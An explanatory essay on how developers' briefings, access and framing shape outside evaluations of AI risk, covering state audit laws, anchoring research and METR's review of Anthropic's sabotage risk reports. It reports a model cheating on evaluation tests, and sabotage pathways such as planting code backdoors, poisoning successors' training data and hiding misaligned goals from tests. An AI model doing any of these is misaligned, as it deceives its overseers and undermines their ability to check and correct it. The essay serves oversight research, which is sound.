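# How developer presence and framing shape outside evaluations of AI risk

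## What outside evaluators do and where the developer comes in

An outside evaluation of an AI system is a judgment of the system's risk by people who do not work for its developer, the company that built it. Governments, insurers and customers want such judgments because the developer has an interest in the result. The developer also holds most of what an evaluator would need to see, including test results, training records and unreleased versions. An evaluator who wants more access than a customer has therefore needs the developer's cooperation, which usually comes with briefings, background documents and a contact person who has opinions about what the results mean. Researchers have studied for decades how this kind of contact affects experts in courts, medicine and financial auditing, but they have hardly begun to study it in AI.

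Three kinds of people make these judgments. Red-teamers try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gets outsiders to do this through its Red Teaming Network, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop where OpenAI's head of red teaming spoke. Reviewers assess whether the evidence supports a risk report, which is the developer's own written argument about how dangerous its systems are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. Public deliberators are members of the public whom an organiser recruits to learn about an issue, discuss it and give a considered view. The nearest AI example is OpenAI's funding of research on "democratic inputs to AI", which Stanford HAI also mentions,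 though that programme was more about how AI systems should behave than how dangerous they are.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose: confirming the developer's own work, testing its safety claims by other methods, or adding expertise that the developer lacks. A reviewer mostly confirms the developer's work, and so sees its conclusion before forming their own. A red-teamer may never see that conclusion but works with whatever version of the system the developer provides. A public deliberator typically knows little about the subject at the start, so the briefing materials may be most of what they ever learn about it.

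### From the choice of evaluator to the published report

At present, the developer nearly always chooses the outside evaluator. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside engagements typically happen when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. The developer also chooses the timing. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge what is meaningful.

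Someone then has to decide exactly what question to test. "Is this system dangerous?" is too vague, so it has to be narrowed, for example to whether the system gives a novice real help with a pathogen, or whether the developer's argument that it does not is sound. The Forum suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from a critical capability threshold, with independent methods added as a model gets close. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but the developer usually writes the threshold and is the first to measure how close the model is to it, so its own result helps determine how thoroughly anyone else checks the model.

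The developer also supplies evidence and access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, while a select few had early or privileged access. They grade audits on four levels, and the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. They consider METR's review of the Anthropic report among the first to reach level 1, which they call the peak of current practice. At that level, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception, and they consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

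Sources disagree on how much information developers should give evaluators. The Forum's principle is that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". Kalkar and colleagues would shift the burden to the developer. The evaluator would write down in advance what it needs, an oversight body would check that the request is proportionate, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so that a company would gain nothing by withholding information. Time also matters, because an evaluator with full access for four days may see less than one with poor access for two months.

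In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over the design of an evaluation from control of the resources it runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. They coded twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of ten member institutes in three international joint testing exercises. Evaluators that had authority over design but did not control the resources were never more than partially independent. That result is partly built into the coding, since an evaluator counts as fully independent only if it can run, publish and continue its work without anyone's approval. The parties who controlled the resources were also often foreign institutions rather than developers. The distinction is still useful here, because a developer can leave an evaluator entirely free to design the tests and still decide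 which ones can be run.

People outside the evaluation see less of the contact during the work than of any other stage. The Frontier Model Forum recommends "iterative feedback cycles between reviewers and developers" for reviews of a whole safety argument. If a reviewer doesn't know why a test stopped early, an engineer can clear up in ten minutes a misunderstanding that might otherwise have lasted a week. In answering, the engineer will also tend to suggest what the early stop means. The developer decides who answers such questions, how fast, and whether in writing or on a call. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the "employee-like access" of embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer. For them, such exchanges can become part of the working day.

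Developers commonly want to comment on the evaluators' draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. Corrections are not always easy to separate from such influence, because the same list of comments may include a correction, such as "The model had no internet access in that test," and an argument, such as "The word 'substantial' overstates this." Kalkar and colleagues would let the company respond only once the findings are final, and would keep its reasons on file and any unresolved dispute visible in the record.

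Publication is the last stage, and much of it depends on the contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access under custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. In the documents they issue with new models, developers sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them and often leave out the methods. A reader can seldom tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Developers can have good security reasons for asking for material to be redacted from a report, but readers can seldom check those reasons.

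The evidence on who decides is fairly strong because it comes from parties with different interests. The Forum represents developers, while *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR and Apollo Research, which need access to do their work. Both sources treat the timing and depth of an evaluation as largely the developer's decision. Neither measures whether this changed any evaluator's conclusion.

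### When influence counts as bias

A developer biases an evaluation when the evaluator's judgment differs from the one the same evaluator would have reached with the same relevant facts but without the developer's framing, selection or presence. Framing means the choice of question, wording, comparison or threshold used to present the facts.

Suppose a reviewer reads a set of test logs and estimates a 20% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task. On a call, an engineer explains that in many of the successful runs the model had found an answer key left in the test folder. The reviewer lowers the estimate to 8%. If the same explanation in a plain note from a neutral party would have lowered it only to 12%, then eight points of the drop come from learning and four from bias. The reviewer experiences a single change of mind and cannot tell the two parts apart.

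Evaluators can have good reason to move toward the developer's view. Developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not, such as which test was broken, which safeguard was switched off, and what the model did in unreported runs. An evaluator who ignored this information to stay independent would do the job worse. The rate of agreement between evaluators and developers therefore cannot show whether the evaluators are biased.

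In this definition, "the same relevant facts" means all the facts that bear on the question, including any that the developer withheld. If a developer ran five experiments and showed the evaluator three, the evaluator's judgment should be compared with the one they would have made after seeing all five. Otherwise, selective disclosure could never count as bias. Because the definition also requires "the same evaluator," a developer that hires a reviewer who was always going to be lenient has not biased that reviewer. The developer has still changed which judgments get made, and the effect on the public record may be just as large, but measuring it requires a comparison with the evaluator someone else would have picked.

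Bias can lead evaluators to overstate risk as well as understate it, though understatement is the more familiar worry. A developer may profit from a reputation for having built something extraordinarily powerful, and an evaluator who has spent a week among enthusiasts and polished demonstrations may overrate what the system can do, which would raise their risk estimate. An evaluator who notices an attempt at persuasion may discount true information or look for faults to prove their independence. Pay can also encourage fault-finding, which is presumably why Kalkar and colleagues want no evaluator to earn more for finding more failures.

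Opposite reactions to the developer complicate measurement. If half of a group moves five points toward the developer's position and the other half moves five points away, the average shift is zero even though every judgment changed. Bias is also different from error, because an evaluator who starts with a mistaken view can be nudged closer to the truth for bad reasons.

### How to read the measurements

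A person can't do the same evaluation twice with a fresh mind, so experimenters randomly assign people to two groups, expose one group to the influence being studied, and compare the results.

Effect size (d) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose reviewers who talk with the developer's staff put the risk of a serious incident at 25% on average, reviewers who get the same facts on paper put it at 30%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The effect size is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed rough labels for effect sizes, with 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels can mislead when experts disagree widely, as they do about AI. If the standard deviation were 25 points, the same five-point difference would give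 an effect size of only 0.2, but it may still be enough to move an estimate past the threshold at which a developer would have to act.

A risk ratio compares how often something happens in the two groups. If 40 of 100 reviewers who met the developer call a system acceptable, compared with 20 of 100 who did not, the risk ratio is 40% divided by 20%, or 2. A ratio of 1 means there is no difference between the groups. "Risk" here means only the probability of the outcome the researchers counted, which may be a good one.

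An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of people who gave an answer divided by the number who did not. In the same example, the odds are 40 to 60 in one group and 20 to 80 in the other, or about 0.67 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The answer was exactly twice as likely in the first group, so an odds ratio of 2.7 does not mean "2.7 times as likely". The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal for rare outcomes, but the gap grows as the outcome becomes more common. If 80 of 100 reviewers approve in one group and 60 of 100 in the other, the odds ratio is again about 2.7, while the risk ratio is only 1.33. Odds ratios appear often because the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them directly, but readers can learn little from a large one until they know how common the outcome was.

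### Voluntary practice and the first state laws

In late 2026 most outside evaluation of AI is still voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations and so have an interest, write that the practice "relies on the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". Anthropic's and OpenAI's September 2026 promises of access do not change that. Anthropic's stated standard is "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", and it is not clear who would settle a dispute over what is enough.

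Two American states have begun to write rules, which cover different stages of an evaluation. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, it requires a yearly outside audit for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to draw up the criteria, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

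| Stage | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The developer must retain an auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other | No developer has to use anyone; the state designates qualified bodies |
| Question | Whether the developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks and reporting | Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods |
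| Evidence and access | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | No right of access |
| Contact | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require work on its premises | The criteria must consider whether the body is free of the assessed party's control |
| Comments on a draft | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Publication | Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and the report, with its own redactions | The designated body reports yearly on its methods and funding, with no duty to publish each evaluation |

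The second row matters most for Illinois. The audit checks compliance, and much of what a large developer must comply with is a framework it wrote itself, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company whose thresholds are too lax. The Act requires the framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and it requires the report on each new model to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require the developer to arrange any outside evaluation of risk beyond what its framework promises.

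The developer decides what to redact, and must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as the need for secrecy allows. Lawyers at DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), found no provision that explicitly gives a state body the right to the unredacted report. This is a little puzzling, because the Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests. The drafters evidently thought the state might hold such a report, but did not say how it would get one.

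California's law encourages audits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Evaluators may be paid by the company they assess if the payment does not depend on the result. Developers also have a say in the standards, because the working groups that advise on them must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, that sets up a register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive the framework was a "first step" toward a system in which more audits are required or expected.

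Other governments had gone less far by October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues compiled their list. Connecticut had set up a pilot with up to five verification bodies, and Virginia had commissioned a study. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by federally licensed organisations.

Both state laws address money and formal control, the parts of the problem that are easiest to define in a statute. The audit rules in Illinois and the designation criteria in California don't specifically address how a developer may brief an evaluator, or whether the evaluator should see the evidence before the developer's conclusion. Such rules would be hard to draft now because nobody has established how much these choices matter in AI. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as an open problem and call for research into how evaluators'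 cognitive biases, competing interests and working conditions shape their conclusions about AI systems. They think disclosure and recusal can handle financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. They suggest starting with older work on auditing and professional judgment, and note that forensic science had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect its examiners from bias.

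## How a developer's number pulls later estimates

A reviewer of a risk report often reads the developer's conclusion before the evidence, and the conclusion may include a number, such as a 0.1% chance of a serious incident. Psychologists have studied for fifty years how the first number people see affects their later estimates. They call the number an anchor and its effect anchoring.

The standard demonstration of this effect is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which the experimenters had rigged to stop only at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number they saw, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65, even though the number was irrelevant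 to the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on a number they work out for themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and got a median of 2,250. Students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512, presumably because their first few steps produced smaller numbers. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people likewise underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, because they start from the small chance that any one part fails and adjust upwards too little. Suppose an AI system has ten safeguards, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, and one failure is enough to cause harm. The overall chance of harm is about 18%, but a reviewer who keeps reading "2%" in a risk report may well anchor on it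 and settle on something lower, even if the report gives no overall estimate.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), proposed a way to compare the pull across questions. Their anchoring index is

(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. Unlike the effect size d, the index does not depend on how much people's estimates vary.

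The researchers first asked a separate group to estimate 15 quantities with no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the study, 53 Berkeley students answered without anchors and 103 received them. Estimates shifted towards the anchors on all 15 questions.

The index describes an anchor's effect on a group. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that scores of individual susceptibility were not reliable, so a developer or regulator could not use these scores to pick out reviewers who resist anchors.

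### Professionals and large samples

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them a ten-page information packet in which the listing price varied. Agents who read $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who read $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The difference in valuations divided by the difference in listing prices gives an anchoring index of 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students. Few agents named the listing price among their main considerations. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 0.67 for professional agents.

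A listing price carries some information, since sellers usually have reasons for what they ask, but even a number from a dice throw can influence judgments. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and threw two dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, to set the prosecutor's demand in months. Participants who threw 9 gave an average sentence of 7.8 months, and those who threw 3 gave 5.3 months. Experienced professionals were no less affected than others. The same researchers' textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a related experiment in which judges who read a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who read a demand of 12 months, even though the demand came from a computer science student.

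An AI reviewer would not necessarily do better than a human one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a shoplifting test in which the outputs of a model called Jev also implied longer sentences after a dice total of 9 than after a total of 3.

The original finding has held up in much larger samples. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version of the United Nations question in which people estimated the number of African countries. The pull was nearly twice as strong when they estimated the height of the tallest redwood tree.

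Estimates of probability seem to move less. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, asked Israeli adults whether the chance of a recession in the coming quarter was above or below a given figure, and then for their own estimate. Average estimates differed by only 3.5 percentage points between anchors of 5% and 40%, both of which were below what most people already believed. With anchors of 10% and 80%, the gap grew to 16 points.

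| Question and people | Low and high anchor | Gap between the groups' estimates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members (Tversky and Kahneman) | 10 and 65% | 20 points | 0.36 |
| African countries in the UN (*Twin-2K-500*, first test) | 12 and 65 | 21.9 | 0.41 |
| Tallest redwood (*Twin-2K-500*, first test) | 85 and 1,000 feet | 674 feet | 0.74 |
| House value, estate agents (Northcraft and Neale) | $65,900 and $83,900 | $7,379 | 0.41 |
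| Prison sentence, judges (*Anchoring effect*) | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months | about 0.36 |
| Prison sentence, dice (*Playing dice with criminal sentences*) | 3 and 9 months | 2.5 months | 0.42 |
| Chance of recession (Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues) | 5 and 40% | 3.5 points | 0.10 |
| Chance of recession, new anchors (Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues) | 10 and 80% | 16.1 points | 0.23 |

Most rows use averages rather than medians, so the indices are only roughly comparable. A single index can also mislead. In a further round of the recession experiment, which used 51 different anchors, every anchor from 0 to 40% produced an average estimate of about 43%. Estimates rose mainly as the anchor increased from 40 to 55%, a range close to what people already believed, and again from 80 to 90%. A developer's implausibly low number might therefore lower estimates no more than a moderately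 low one.

Part of the pull also lasts for days. When Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked the same people again about nine days later, without repeating the anchor, the 16-point gap had shrunk to 4.7 points. An evaluator who reads the developer's estimate on the first day of a two-week review could still be influenced by it when writing the conclusion.

In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes from the anchoring literature and found an average of 0.825 on a scale nearly identical to Cohen's d. That is large by Cohen's labels, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But they found smaller or no effects when the anchor was a random number, measured something different from the question, or merely happened to be nearby. The dice result is therefore striking but probably a poor guide to how much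 random numbers usually affect estimates.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, also found that less informative anchors had a weaker effect. Distraction and more extreme anchors increased the effect, while putting the anchor on a separate page made little or no difference. People who felt they knew more about a subject were less anchored, which is in tension with the finding on experienced lawyers. One possible reason is that sentencing has no correct answer to check against, so a lawyer can know the law well and still be unsure of the number. Someone who knows AI well can be unsure of a risk estimate for the same reason.

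A developer's risk estimate has most of the features of a strong anchor, since it addresses the same question as an outside evaluator's estimate, uses the same units, and comes from a party that knows the system well. A competing estimate may not cancel its influence. A meta-analysis of legal experiments, quoted by Palo Alto University, found that a defendant's counter-figure worked to some extent but did not substantially weaken the influence of the claimant's initial demand.

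### Why estimates move

On Tversky and Kahneman's account, people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems acceptable, so they tend to stop too soon. A reviewer who starts at a developer's estimate of 0.1% might consider 0.2%, then 0.5%, and stop there because 0.5% is defensible, though 5% would have been too. More recently, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that people adjust in a single direction away from the anchor. They recommend discarding the current model but still think some adjustment model has the most potential. One candidate is that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme, which the experiments in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) support. A reviewer who would estimate 10% from the evidence would have to say the developer was wrong by a factor of 100, and may be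 reluctant to do so.

Another explanation is selective recall. To judge whether the anchor could be right, people look for facts that fit it, then remember those facts most easily when they make their own estimate. A reviewer who asks "could it really be 0.1%?" will think of the safeguards that held and the attacks that failed. Selective recall would explain why an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affects estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues think their results fit this account, because the effect lasted for days and stayed specific to the question. The results in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* fit adjustment, or an account based on noise in people's answers, better than they fit selective recall. If selective recall is the cause, an anchored reviewer's written reasons will be one-sided too, so a reader cannot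 use them to check the number. It would also make sense, in that case, to ask reviewers why the developer's figure might be wrong.

The remaining explanation involves no mistake. The developer has watched the system for months, so its estimate is evidence, and a sensible reviewer gives it some weight. Suppose a reviewer would reach an estimate *x* from the evidence alone, sees the developer's number *a*, and settles on

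(1 − *w*)*x* + *wa*,

where *w* is the weight given to the developer. If two similar groups see different numbers, their final estimates will differ by *w* times the difference between those numbers. The anchoring index is then simply *w*. If the reviewer and the developer are equally reliable and make independent errors, the most accurate *w* is 0.5. An index of 0.4, typical of the experiments above, could then mean that reviewers trusted the developer slightly too little.

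The developer's number deserves much less weight when those conditions fail. If the reviewer has already read everything behind the number, it adds little except the developer's judgment, and a reviewer who gives it half the weight is counting much of the same evidence twice. If the developer has biased its estimate downward, the reviewer should correct for that before averaging.

The pull of a developer's estimate is hard to classify as bias, because the estimate may partly reflect facts that the evaluator never saw. To the extent that it does, an evaluator who moves towards it is learning from the developer.

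Random anchors partly help to separate bias from inference. Nobody can learn about a criminal case from dice, so any effect the dice have on a judgment is bias. Random anchors have a weaker effect on average than ordinary ones, which suggests that some of the effect of ordinary anchors comes from inference. But the difference between the two effects would not measure inference alone, because people may also search harder for supporting facts when a number seems credible.

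### Very small probabilities

Most of these experiments used quantities of ordinary size. AI risk reports often deal with probabilities well below 1%, where people have much less intuition for the numbers and the way they are asked to answer can greatly change their estimates.

The clearest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Its research director described the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 2%, between the medians of a group of highly accurate forecasters (0.38%) and of AI experts (3%). When the researchers then asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and gave eight or ten examples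 of known low-probability events, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. The median for human extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. The examples clearly had some effect, because when the institute removed the lowest ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest that remained. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only want to say that the risk is very low and pick whatever number conveys that. In the second case, their beliefs hardly changed and the numbers were never precise measurements of them. When Karger spoke, the institute had not run the comparison on accurate forecasters or AI experts, so the results don't show whether specialists' estimates would shift by a similar factor.

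Percentages are poorly suited to risks between 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Most people use them for everyday chances between 1 and 99%, and someone who means "very unlikely" will often say 1 or 2%. Smaller risks require strings of zeros after the decimal point. With "1 in X", each further power of ten adds only one zero, and the number looks bigger as the risk gets smaller. People also see this format mostly in discussions of lotteries and lightning strikes, so the two formats suggest different starting points for an estimate.

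Asking people for the odds on a given value, instead of asking for the value itself, can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the true answer. They showed the group's median values to a second group and asked for the odds that each was too high. Odds consistent with the first group's answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. A reviewer who states the risk directly may therefore sound more certain than one who estimates how likely the developer's figure is to be too low.

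Format sometimes matters less. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, researchers randomly varied the reference values, units and answer boxes that people used to predict the results of three economics studies. These changes generally had little effect on the forecasts, perhaps because people were predicting experimental results rather than remote catastrophes.

A developer that designs the answer form or supplies the comparisons can influence a risk estimate without giving its own. A slider in whole percentages makes 1% the smallest answer above zero, while a list of plane crashes and asteroid strikes encourages answers in the millionths. Karger's colleagues are testing formats on questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from a bee sting, to find out which produce the most accurate estimates.

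### An invented example with two panels

The numbers in this example are invented. Two panels of reviewers read the same evidence about an AI system and estimate the chance that it causes a serious incident within a year. One panel reads that the developer's estimate is 0.1%, and the other reads that it is 10%. The first panel's median estimate is 0.5%, and the second panel's is 3%.

On the ordinary scale, the index is 2.5 ÷ 9.9, or about 0.25. This treats the step from 0.1% to 1.1% as equal to the step from 9% to 10%, although the first multiplies the risk by eleven and the second by only 1.1. For small probabilities, it makes more sense to compare ratios by taking logarithms first. The developer's estimates differ by a factor of 100, which is 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the panels' medians differ by a factor of 6, which is 0.78. On the logarithmic scale, the index is therefore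 0.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.39.

If the pull were equally strong along the whole scale, a developer that cut its published estimate to a tenth would lower the panel's median to about 41% of its previous value. The recession experiment gives reason not to rely on that assumption.

An index of this size is realistic, at least for the public. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked people whether the average household gave more or less than either 120 or 12,000 shekels a year to charity, figures that also differ by a factor of 100. Estimates differed by 0.74 logarithmic units in one round and 0.83 in another, which gives indices of 0.37 and 0.42.

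If the organisers assigned reviewers at random and the panels were large enough, the test would show that the developer's number caused the gap. If reviewers' estimates had a standard deviation of 1 logarithmic unit (a factor of ten), the effect size would be 0.78, and each panel would need about 26 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. That many qualified reviewers may be hard to find.

The two panels alone would not show whether the low or the high number shifted the panelists' estimates. A third panel that saw no developer estimate could show this. If its median were 2.8%, nearly all the movement would have come from the low number, while if it were 0.55%, nearly all would have come from the high one.

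Even with a third panel, the test would not show which estimate was closest to the truth, or how much of the gap was bias. Reviewers who believed the developer had seen more evidence than they had would be right to move their estimates toward the developer's. Giving every panel the developer's full evidence would weaken that reason, but reviewers might still reasonably defer to the developer's skill in interpreting it.

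Giving panels different estimates also raises an ethical problem, because the developer has only one real estimate and at least one panel would read a false one. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues avoid deception by asking only whether the answer is above or below a number, without saying where the number came from. Organisers could do the same with AI reviewers, but they would then measure the effect of an unexplained number, which may well be weaker than the effect of the developer's own estimate.

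## How the developer's claim sets the question

A risk report gives its reviewer a number to anchor on, along with the developer's choices about which dangers to discuss, how to define the key terms, how much danger is too much, and what to conclude. Someone assessing a system from scratch has to make all these choices. A reviewer can reconsider them, but only after noticing that the developer made them.

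### Reviewing and producing

In notes from 2026, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research sorts outside risk assessments in several ways. He distinguishes work that generates facts, for example by attacking a company's monitoring system to see what it misses, from work that analyses what known facts imply about risk. He thinks the two need different skills and perhaps different organisations. He also asks whether assessors turn private evidence into public conclusions, whether they judge present dangers or a developer's readiness for later ones, and how easily readers can compare developers.

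Shlegeris also lists thirteen kinds of project in a table and marks nearly every one as the work of either a "reviewer" or a "producer". METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage report counts as reviewing. AI Lab Watch, which rated developers on their safety practices, only analysed existing evidence, but Shlegeris still lists it as a producer, presumably because it chose its own questions.

METR has worked in both roles. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without permission. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, would like to see more work of this kind. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public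 claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. If she is right, an auditor could check every claim flawlessly and still miss the main danger. She wants investigators to form their own hypotheses about risk and look for evidence on them.

### What a reviewer inherits

A reviewer first adopts the developer's threat model, its account of how harm could come about. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic divided sabotage into nine pathways, such as a model planting a backdoor in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. In its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it listed eight, having dropped leaks that sabotage the developer. METR rated the pathways one by one, and both times it agreed that low risk on every listed pathway would mean low sabotage risk overall. Those two judgments are compatible, since METR had already accepted that leaks contributed little. But a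 reviewer who works down a list will spend most of the available hours on its entries, which leave out any danger the developer didn't think of.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals with this partly by making "Threat modeling is sufficient" one of the claims it defends. Reviewers can then object that a danger is missing, though they still have to think of it themselves. The report covers misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. An outside explanation, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), points out that this list is not exhaustive. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) questions the decision to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models.

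The reviewer also adopts the developer's definitions. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". This excludes harm that people do with a model's help, and any harm short of catastrophe. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the model having no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR complains that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of bad behaviour would be evidence of such goals. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although its methods differed between the two. Without a standard, METR could call this troubling but could not show that the cheating contradicted Anthropic's claim.

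The developer also sets the threshold. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate research. METR objected that a model could run every experiment while people chose the direction, and so greatly speed up AI progress without meeting that threshold. A reviewer can object to the threshold, but it still determines what Anthropic has to do.

The developer's claim also gives the reviewer a default answer. Each row of METR's tables starts with Anthropic's claim and ends with an entry such as "agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain". METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, so even a large gap in the evidence isn't critical if METR believes the conclusion for another reason. A reviewer asked how large the risk is can reply that nobody knows, but one asked whether they agree that it is very low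 will more naturally look for reasons to disagree, and agree if there are none. In March 2026, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests, but still agreed that the overall risk was very low.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Engineers had this argument long before AI developers wrote risk reports. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will usually find evidence that it is, so Leveson wanted them to try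 to show that it is unsafe.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up most of the aircraft's safety case in the preceding years, and the Ministry of Defence had finished it. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report for the government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete.

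The project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the customer was to accept the work, asked no useful questions there, and later supported the safety case without having read BAE's reports.

The Nimrod case is weaker evidence about framing than it first looks. QinetiQ failed mainly because it did not do its job, and a reviewer who hasn't read an argument can hardly have absorbed its assumptions. METR, by contrast, reads Anthropic's reports closely and sends back dozens of questions. The more relevant failure is the belief that a long record without an accident showed the aircraft was safe, when the design flaws behind the fire had been there for decades. METR has also relied on weeks or months of incident-free use of Anthropic's models, though openly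 and along with other evidence.

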